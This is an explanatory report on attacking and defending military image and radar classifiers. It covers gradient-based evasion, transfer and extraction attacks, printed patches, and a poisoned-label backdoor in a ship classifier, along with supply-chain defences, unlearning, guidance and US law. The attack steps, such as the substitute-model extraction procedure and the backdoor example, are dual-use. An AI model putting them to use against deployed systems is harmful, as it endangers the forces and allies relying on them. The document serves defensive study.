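Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It labels a ship a destroyer if the total is positive and a tanker if it is negative. A photograph of a destroyer scores 0.6. An attacker changes each pixel by ε = 0.01, less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image, lowering pixels with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by 1, to −0.4, and the model labels the destroyer a tanker.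 Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01.

Stronger attacks change the input in many small steps and keep the total change within a limit. The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label, or look for one pattern that fools the model on most pictures. An attacker who lacks the model's parameters can estimate useful changes from its answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

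### What a leaked copy adds

An attack transfers better between models that are more alike. Suppose a second model's weights are the same size as the first's, and 85% of them have the same sign. The change designed for the first model then lowers the second model's score by 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. If the photograph also scored 0.6 on the second model, it now scores −0.1 and the attack works. If only 75% of the signs matched, the score would fall by 0.5, to 0.1, and the attack would fail.

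When allies use identical models, an attack that works on one copy should work on the others. An opponent who recovers the joint ship classifier from one navy's drone has white-box access to the version all three navies use, and can test changes for months without sending a query that anyone might notice.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) measured the value of such knowledge in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research institute RAND. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, until it classified 73% of clean images correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker different amounts of information:

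| What the attacker knows | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|
| Neither the training data nor the architecture | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| Both, but not the parameters | 10% |
| The parameters as well | 8% |

An attack transferred from another model cut accuracy by 55 percentage points, and stealing the parameters cut it by ten more. Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting the parameters and training data first, although knowing the architecture helped this attacker about as much as knowing the data. They caution that the figures will differ for other models. The attacker in this test could change every pixel of an image, which an enemy vehicle's crew cannot do to the images from a drone's camera.

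### Copying a model through its answers

An opponent who cannot steal the model file can try model extraction, which means copying the model by querying it. The earlier classifier that separates two ship types by length is easy to copy because it has so few parameters. It gives a 149 m ship a 27% chance of being the long type and a 152 m ship an 88% chance. The log-odds are −1 and 2, and a straight line through these two points gives both the boundary, 150 m, and how sharply the confidence changes there. If the model returned only labels, the attacker could repeatedly query the midpoint of the remaining range, and ten queries would narrow an initial range of 100 to 200 m to about 10 cm.

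A neural network has far too many parameters for this, so the attacker usually trains a substitute:

1. Collect unlabelled pictures of the kind the model was built for.
2. Submit them and record the answers.
3. Train a new model with those answers as the labels.
4. Find pictures on which the new model is unsure, and submit those next.
5. Repeat until the two models agree often enough.

Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible and that even finding a functionally equivalent one is computationally prohibitive. But an attacker who wants to fool a model needs only a copy similar enough that attacks developed on it also work on the original. With access to the hardware, researchers have also recovered simple networks from the electromagnetic signals a device gives off while running them, so a captured drone may leak its model even if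 its software blocks export of the model file.

### Disputes between AI companies

Developers often train a small language model on the answers of their own larger one, a technique called distillation. Doing this with a competitor's model without permission is a form of model extraction. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this, but it did not publish the evidence. DeepSeek's researchers later denied deliberately copying OpenAI's answers, but acknowledged that the web pages in their training data contained text from OpenAI's models, as most recent web collections do.

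Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The counts are Anthropic's own, and the attribution rests on account and network records that outsiders cannot inspect. Even if the counts are right, they don't show how much the answers improved the companies' models. A resemblance between two chatbots would also be weak evidence of copying, since both may have trained on the same chatbot text from the web.

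### When one ally hosts the model

If one navy hosts the ship classifier and its partners only send queries, a crashed drone no longer contains the model. The host can record every query, block a suspicious account, and replace the model for everyone at once. But the drones then need a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam.

A query limit slows an intruder who is using a partner's account. At 200 queries a day, an attack that needs 1,000 takes five days, or one day with five accounts. Anthropic's figures, if correct, average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a generous limit on each account would have blocked few of them. Vassilev and colleagues advise caution with query limits and with detection of suspicious queries, because well-resourced attackers can evade both. An alliance has an advantage over a commercial service because it knows its users and can ask why one of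 them has submitted 1,000 nearly identical images of the same frigate. Extraction is harder to detect because its queries can be ordinary, varied photographs.

Allies can also use different versions of a model, so that stealing one does not give an attacker white-box access to the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar idea, "shelved models", in which the defender splits the training data, trains a separate model on each part, uses one and keeps the others in reserve until a theft. With three parts, the models were only 10% to 12% accurate under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The researchers therefore consider shelving worthwhile only if theft is likely. Three navies that each trained a model on their own third of the images would face much the same trade-off. They could instead train different architectures on the pooled data, but judging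 by the table, this would protect them only slightly from an attacker who has the data.

### Patches on a real vehicle

To change every pixel of a drone's video, an attacker needs access to the network that carries it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder with that access could do more destructive things. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for someone already inside, ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

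An opponent outside the network has to change the object itself. In laboratory demonstrations that Vassilev and colleagues describe, printed spectacle frames misled face recognition and black and white stickers misled a classifier of road signs. To make a pattern that survives changes of view, the attacker simulates many distances, angles and lighting conditions and looks for the patch p that makes

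average over views t of ℓ( f( t(x with p) ), y )

as large as possible. Fooling an object detector is harder than fooling a classifier, because the detector examines many overlapping boxes of different sizes and the patch has to work in all the relevant ones.

For the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether printed patches on a Jeep could fool object detectors. A drone filmed the Jeep from up to 400 feet (about 120 m) as it drove through desert and dense foliage, with and without the patches. The researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detectors. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection to nearly zero. On the real Jeep, they sometimes made a detector report two objects instead of one, but they stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

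With the same camera, a patch that works at 100 feet would have to be 250 times as wide to look the same from 25,000 feet. The RAND team therefore estimates that patches against high-altitude surveillance would have to be at least the size of football fields, too large to use on moving vehicles. A longer lens would restore some of the detail, so altitude alone does not determine whether a patch can work. But the detectors could still find the Jeep in images too coarse to show the pattern, and a longer lens would not necessarily change that.

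Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This assumes that the failures are evenly spread. Successive frames look almost alike, so a patch that works from one angle may keep working until the angle changes, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

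The evidence from these flights has other limits. Two of the detectors were not designed for desert scenes, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. Zhang and colleagues report no flights in rain or haze, which would blur the pattern but could also hide the vehicle from the detector. They studied only attempts to hide objects. Decoys that flood analysts with false detections might be easier, because they don't have to conceal anything.

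Elie Alhajjar (2022) of the US Military Academy is more worried. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions*, an essay for the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, he argues that armed forces will use AI in enemy-held areas, where the opponent has the time and ability to prepare such attacks, but he reports no tests. Both views can be right about different cases. Because the opponent controls the scene but seldom controls the camera, a sign beside a road that every robotic vehicle must take is a better place for an adversarial patch than the roof of a truck.

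### Radar and voice recognition

An opponent can disturb a radar image with a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a strong echo back to the radar. A reflector one foot wide can appear as a bright spot large enough to obscure nearby objects. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector on synthetic-aperture radar scenes built from MSTAR vehicle images, with simulated reflectors added. The detector's mean average precision, which depends on both finding a vehicle and naming its type, fell from 57% to 32% with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, and stayed at 57% with reflectors placed at random.

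After the researchers retrained the detector on scenes with reflectors, it scored 56%. They conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide, particularly because the bright spots attract attention and might prompt the other side to send a camera. They tested only one size of reflector and expect that a large enough one would cover a vehicle completely. Published attacks on MSTAR classifiers had also been digital. A transmitter that sends false echoes could be more effective, but it would fool human analysts as well, so the weakness is in the radar, not the AI.

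In a test on recorded speech, simple tricks beat the sophisticated attack. A system that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered Mandarin recordings:

| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack (computed, inaudible noise) | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which its inventors designed to make software transcribe the wrong words, not to disguise a speaker. Still, real fraudsters also tend to use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the face-recognition service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Researchers who examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not confidently classify found 100 attempts at evasion,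 which used cropping, masking and blurring instead of gradients.

### Several sensors at once

Zhang and colleagues, like Arif, recommend combining different types of sensor, but they did not test a combined system. They warn against simply taking a majority vote among the sensors. Their example, which involved no attacker, is the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her. The software also discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. A better design keeps tracking an object while its label is uncertain, so that one sensor's mistake does not erase what the others have recorded.

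Allies have begun to test such systems together. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes a trial in South Australia in late 2023, in which Australian scientists simulated electronic, electro-optical and navigation attacks on British and American robotic ground vehicles. The US Defense Department called this rigorous red teaming, in which testers play the enemy, but Cooper gives no results.

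### What GARD and SABER have published

The US defence research agency DARPA has run two programmes on these attacks. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) aimed for defences against broad categories of attack rather than individual ones. DARPA's *GARD* page lists what the researchers released, including a testing platform called Armory, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a collection of images for measuring how well printed patches fool object detectors. According to DefenseScoop (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek called the resulting defences state of the art and said the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the tools. Neither source includes figures on how well the defences work.

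SABER, its successor in practice, builds a red team to attack complete systems under battlefield conditions. DARPA acknowledges on its *SABER* page that nobody has demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, so the risks to deployed systems remain largely unknown. This lack of evidence fits RAND's doubts about patches, but it does not show that the systems are safe. DARPA reports that the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, is especially concerned about adversaries who combine several kinds of attack.

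SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* outlines a programme of about two years, with exercises first on uncrewed ground vehicles with colour cameras and lidar, then on drones with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA tells bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team will have to consider several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about its targets. Such exercises could fill two gaps in the RAND study, which tested each sensor separately and used patches designed with full knowledge of the detectors, but DARPA's descriptions of SABER contain no results.

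### Training on attacked pictures

Many defences against evasion have failed soon after publication. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs and another that defeated 13 defences. Adversarial training has held up better. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers, which means making

(1/n) · Σᵢ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ )

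as small as possible. For each picture xᵢ, the software first looks for the most harmful change δ within the limit ε and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed picture. If the search takes ten gradient steps, training takes about eleven times as much computation.

A model trained on altered pictures to resist attack is usually less accurate on clean ones, and Smith and colleagues found that this training can make the training photographs easier to reconstruct. The model also resists mainly the kinds of change it was trained on. Retraining the radar detector on scenes with reflectors helped it resist reflectors, but the RAND team did not test it against other kinds of interference.

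### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed into its best-known form, gives a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label the model gives most often. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change shorter than

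R = σ/2 · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. In the 10,000-pixel photograph above, changing every pixel by 0.005 gives a length of 0.5, which is within the radius. The fast gradient attack changes every pixel by 0.01, which gives a length of 1 and is outside the radius.

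Changing a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1. A painted patch of 20 × 20 pixels that changes each pixel by 0.5 has a length of 10, about 16 times the radius. The guarantee does not cover this patch, although the patch may still fail. The guarantee also does not cover a new viewing angle, which can change nearly every pixel without anyone touching the vehicle.

A larger σ can extend the radius, but it also adds more noise to the picture of the ship, which lowers pA and the model's accuracy. The software can only estimate pA by running the model on many noisy copies. If it uses 1,000 copies per frame, a drone that could otherwise process 30 frames a second would need more than half a minute for each frame. Smoothing guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so it can certify a mistake the model already makes, such as labeling a destroyer as a tanker.

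## Securing the training pipeline from intake to release

A guarantee that a model's answer will stay the same is of little use if the model learned the wrong answer from false labels. To prevent that, a navy has to control what enters its training pipeline and be able to trace it later. Suppose one of the three navies, the host, trains the joint ship classifier, and an ally sends it 100,000 labelled images. Of these, 300 show destroyers with a painted mark, and an intruder on the ally's network has changed their labels to "tanker" without the ally noticing. These pictures make up 0.3% of the delivery and 0.1% of the pooled set of 300,000.

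### Hashes and signatures on delivery

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always returns 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel in an image gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same hash, though such files must exist because there are more possible files than hashes.

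Creating two files with the same hash is easier than creating a file that matches the hash of a given one. Creating such a pair is still infeasible for SHA-256, but researchers have done it for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1. If the navies relied on MD5, an attacker could prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, get the harmless one approved and deliver the malicious one.

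The ally lists the name and hash of every image and label file in a manifest, and signs the hash of that manifest. Signing requires a private key that only the ally should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The older signature method RSA shows the arithmetic. Let the public key be the pair 3 and 33, the private key 7 and the hash 4. The ally computes

4⁷ mod 33 = 16

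where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33, and sends 16 as the signature. The host computes

16³ mod 33 = 4

and compares this with the hash of the manifest it received. If someone had changed the manifest on the way, the two numbers would differ. Anyone can work out this private key from the factors of 33, but real RSA keys are over 600 digits long. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the check as decrypting the signature, which roughly fits RSA but not the many methods that only return "valid" or "invalid". The NSA and its partners recommend newer signatures that should also withstand quantum computers.

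These checks reveal any change made after the ally signed the data, and they stop an outsider from sending images in the ally's name unless the outsider has stolen the ally's signing key. The host must have obtained the public key by a route it trusts, or an attacker could supply both a key and a matching signature. The checks cannot detect errors or tampering from before the signing, so the 300 labels that the intruder falsified before the ally signed them still pass.

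Hashing the whole delivery takes less than seven minutes if each image is 2 MB and the computer hashes 500 MB a second.

Deliveries within NATO can also carry confidentiality labels, which are separate from training labels. STANAG 4774 defines how to write them, and NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) covers ways to keep such metadata attached to a file as it moves between organisations. NATO also wants data in its shared stores to carry descriptive metadata under STANAG 5636 so that users can find it. According to the software company Isode (2026), which expects wide adoption, NATO is moving to make the confidentiality labels mandatory. These labels help keep images from people without clearance, but they do not show whether the training labels are correct, so they would not reveal a destroyer mislabelled as a tanker.

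### Quarantine and content tests

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to put outside data on dedicated, isolated systems and test it there automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. The host should therefore first open the images, and any unfamiliar model, on a computer that holds no keys or other data, so that a malicious file can do little harm. Malware that stays inactive during the tests can still get through.

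The content tests include the statistical searches for poison described earlier, and people should also look at some of the images. In a random sample of n images, the chance of including at least one of the 300 is

1 − 0.997ⁿ

or 26% for 100 images and 95% for 1,000. At ten seconds per image, looking at 1,000 takes less than three hours. But a reviewer may not recognise a distant destroyer. If reviewers spot only one false label in five, the chance of finding any among 1,000 images falls to about 45%.

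A reviewer who finds a deliberately mislabelled example may take it for an honest mistake. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, so an error rate of 0.3% would look unusually good. Reviewers should therefore check whether the errors have something in common, such as the same ship or labeller.

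### An append-only record

The host now enters the images in a provenance record, which shows where each image came from and what anyone has done to it. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only ledger, to which people can add entries but in which they cannot change old ones unnoticed. One way to build it is to let each hash cover the one before:

hᵢ = H( hᵢ₋₁ , recordᵢ )

If an insider alters record 500, its hash, h₅₀₀, changes, and so does every later hash. The insider could recompute all of them, so each ally should keep its own copy of the latest hash for comparison.

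Anyone who revises the data signs the revision. If the host permanently crops or resizes an image, the new version gets its own entry and the original stays. Before each training run, the software verifies the database's certificate and stops if the check fails. This check exposes an insider who swaps images after reviewers have approved them. An insider authorized to make changes can still add a false entry, but has to sign it.

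The record does not block the 300 images either, but it can make them much easier to find later if the ally sends its own history of the images along with them. If the record begins only when the host receives the images, it shows that they came from the ally, but not which contractor labelled them or when someone changed the labels.

### Training and evaluation

The host trains the model on computers without an internet connection and pins the software by fixing the exact version and hash of every package. Pinning would have blocked the fake PyTorch component of December 2022, because its hash would not have matched. It would not have helped a developer who pinned one of the malicious YOLO versions, but isolation limits the damage in that case because malware cannot send stolen keys out of a disconnected network. Neither measure detects the 300 false labels, which the training software fits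 just as it fits the true ones.

The navies need to evaluate the model on test images that nobody who supplies or handles the training data can change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a comparison with reference data is invalid if that data is also poisoned. Each navy could contribute test images and keep them off the training network. This test catches availability poisoning and many honest mistakes, but it misses the backdoor because no test image shows the painted mark.

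### Signing the model and listing its ingredients

Model signing applies the same method to the finished model. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, announced a free tool for signing models of any format and size. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the tool and followed it in June 2025 with a specification. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), presents the specification as a way to verify that models are authentic and untampered. According to Google (2025), users can check that they have exactly the model its developers created. If those developers trained a backdoor into the model, it would still pass this check.

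There is some evidence that platforms are adopting model signing. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's platform for data and models, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. This spares authors extra work, but if an attacker hijacks an author's account, the platform may sign the attacker's model too. Signatures protect only users who check them, and the number of signed models does not show how many users do.

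With an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), the allies can see what went into the model. For the ship classifier, it would list the public model that the host started from, the three navies' datasets with their hashes, the software versions and the test results. CycloneDX, a format for software inventories, has covered machine-learning models since 2023, and SPDX, another such format, has covered AI systems and datasets since 2024. The Australian Cyber Security Centre still calls AIBOMs "emerging". An AIBOM is easy to write if the pipeline already records everything, but a supplier that scraped its data from thousands of websites may be able to list only broad categories.

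An AIBOM does not block attacks by itself. The supplier writes it, so it can be incomplete or false. Even an accurate AIBOM can miss an attack, since the host in this example would list the ally's delivery without knowing that it contains false labels.

An ally could check the list by repeating the training, as software engineers do with reproducible builds. If it runs the same code on the same data with the same random numbers and gets a model with the same hash, the host cannot have changed the parameters afterwards without recording it. This check would not catch the 300 images, since both runs use them. An exact match is also hard to get, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change the result. Suppose a processor rounds each sum to two decimal places and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends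 at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 0.008 to 0.01 and ends at 1.01.

Graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies between runs, and the small differences this causes grow over many training steps. PyTorch can enforce a fixed order for many operations, though this usually makes them slower. According to its documentation, identical results are still not guaranteed on different hardware or software versions. The ally therefore needs nearly the same equipment as the host, and the second run doubles the computation.

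Finally, the host enters the model in a registry of versions that the navies have tested and approved, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends. Computers on the ships and drones load only models in this registry. This stops an attacker from replacing the model with another file or reinstalling an old version with a known flaw. A signature alone would not prevent the reinstallation, because the old version's signature remains valid.

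### Recalling the model

After release, the navies monitor the model's inputs and answers. Monitoring can catch crude failures, but a backdoor has no visible effect until a marked destroyer appears. Suppose the ally discovers the intrusion two months later and sends the host a signed list of the 300 images' hashes. The host cropped the images before training, which changed their hashes, but the provenance record links each original to its cropped copies. The AIBOMs then show which models the host trained on those copies.

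The navies can withdraw the model within minutes by removing it from the registry. Ships and drones then go back to the previous version, provided it was not trained on the same images, though it may recognise fewer ships. A drone without a radio link will keep using the bad model until it returns. The registry could issue approvals that expire after, say, 30 days, but then an enemy who jams the link for long enough could disable a sound model. A false claim that a model is compromised would also help an attacker if it led to a recall, so the navies should test the claim before they discard anything valuable.

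An alliance that withdraws a bad model also has to withdraw the models built from it. A partner may have fine-tuned the model, or reduced its weights to 4-bit numbers to run on a drone, and every such copy has a different hash from the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced families among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found sprawling lines of descent that differ widely in size. An alliance can track its models better than the public ecosystem does if it requires an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) for every derived model.

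The cleanest repair is to retrain the model without the 300 images. For a ship classifier, this may be quite cheap. If training takes a day on eight graphics processors at an assumed $2 an hour each, it costs $384, and the new round of tests and approvals will probably cost more. Retraining a large language model can cost far more. Meta reported using 30.84 million processor hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost about $62 million at the same price.

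Retraining works only if the ally has found all the bad images. If the intruder changed 600 and the ally found 300, the new model will be trained on the other 300. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), by Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, reports that most methods, including retraining from scratch, worked only when most of the manipulated data had been identified. The host should therefore leave out everything the intruder could have changed, such as all the images labelled through one account over several months. It can do this only if the record goes back that far.

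Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed a faster form of retraining in *Machine Unlearning*. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each answer. To remove an image, the developer retrains only the model that used it, starting from a version saved before it was trained on that image. This was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast as retraining everything on two simple datasets, and 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet.

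The saving depends on where the bad images are. With 50 parts, one bad image affects 2% of the data. But if the host has spread 300 bad images at random, the expected number of affected parts is

50 · (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰) ≈ 49.9

and the host has to retrain practically everything. If it had kept each labelling contractor's images in as few parts as possible, it might have to retrain only one or two. The drawback is the same as with one model per navy, since each model learns from less varied pictures.

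Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. A simple version alternates gradient steps that raise the loss on the bad images with ordinary steps on good ones, which preserve the model's ability to recognise ships. This can fail, as the ship classifier with the painted mark shows. Its score was length − 150 + v · t, and the backdoor had set v to −200. Suppose all the bad images show ships of 250 m, and unlearning raises v to −90. A marked 250 m ship now scores +10, so the classifier gets all 300 bad images right and the repair seems to have worked. But a marked 200 m ship scores −40, so the classifier still assigns it to the wrong type.

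Experiments with real networks support this concern. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several approximate unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget and with the poisoned data already identified. A navy may not know which data is poisoned. Goel and colleagues had limited success with one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, which reduced the harm when they had identified only a small part of the bad data.

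| Response | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Minutes, if devices are connected | Leaves the navies with an older model; may miss derived copies |
| Retrain without the bad images | A day or so for a small model; months for a very large one | Keeps any bad images that nobody has found |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually much less than retraining | Often leaves the planted behaviour in place |

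For a ship classifier, the navies should clearly withdraw the model at once and retrain it, using approximate unlearning at most as a stopgap. The 300 pictures also show them the trigger, which they did not know before release. They can add the mark to pictures of other ships, at other angles and distances, and test whether it still changes the new model's output.

### Two sets of official guidance

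Most of these steps appear in two joint publications, neither of which is mandatory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* says defence companies and other organisations "are encouraged" to adopt the May 2025 guidance. The March 2026 guidance lets organisations prioritise measures according to their own risk assessments.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | NSA, CISA and FBI, with one agency each from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom | Australian Cyber Security Centre, with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States |
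| Subject | Data, from collection to deletion | Data, models, software, hardware and outside services |
| Main advice | Signed revisions, an append-only record, encryption, access controls, certificates from suppliers | Quarantine, AIBOMs, a model registry, safe file formats, reproducible builds, security terms in contracts |

The 2026 text began as Australian guidance in October 2025, and that original already had the wider scope. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's list of changes, the main additions in March 2026 were on revising risk management, quarantining data and testing a model's performance. The guidance also advises organisations to prepare for a recall by having an incident plan for their AI supply chain and requiring suppliers to report incidents when they discover them.

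The older guidance tells organisations to log the path that data takes through a system, whereas the newer guidance describes such tracking as still in development. Both can be right, because a navy can record what happens on its own computers long before a common system can follow an image across three countries.

The NSA and its partners also want suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no *known* compromised data. The ally in this example could have signed that certificate in good faith. A more useful contract would require it to share its labelling history and report an intrusion within a fixed time.

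### What the law requires of suppliers

The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security. One of them, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gives the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a policy against threats such as malicious model files, tampering, model extraction and supply-chain attacks. It also requires a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on current practices and gaps.

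*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats, and the Pentagon must then amend its procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it. The protected assets include model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate models. The most capable systems should get protection similar to that of national security systems. However, the Pentagon must weigh security against slower development, and the section sets no deadline for the framework. Only a progress report had a due date, 16 June 2026, which has passed, as the Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets* points out.

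Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on existing schemes, including its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Crowell & Moring's *Finally, The CMMC Final Rule* (2025) says that the middle of its three levels has 110 security requirements, for contractors that handle controlled but unclassified information. In July 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, suspended the second phase, due to start on 10 November, and began a review, but kept the first phase's self-assessments. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a survey by Redspin, a company that carries out CMMC assessments, in which 78.2% of suppliers were still working towards certification or already had it.

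The older cyber-security clauses in defence contracts are enforceable. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that two companies paid to settle allegations that they had neglected required controls and security plans, although the government alleged no actual breach. But these clauses mainly protect information from disclosure. A contractor could meet all 110 requirements and still train a model on 300 false labels sent by an ally.

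Narrower rules come closer to an AIBOM. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI in software development to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. It covers AI that writes or tests software, so it would not apply to the ship classifier itself. The US civilian purchasing agency's contract clause for language models, effective from 19 October, goes further. It requires notice of model changes and incidents and passes some duties on to subcontractors, as Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains.

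Two senators have proposed a reporting duty for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers, according to Vincent's October article *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). Suppliers would have to report acute national security risks within 72 hours and disclose how they prevent model weights from being stolen or tampered with, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The thresholds include at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts, so the bill would not normally cover a small labelling company.

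Allied law does not fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to take measures against data poisoning where appropriate, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Pentagon also wants to move quickly. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* lists both the security duties from Congress and a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement" from the department's January 2026 orders. The ally in this example did not discover the intrusion until two months after the model's release.
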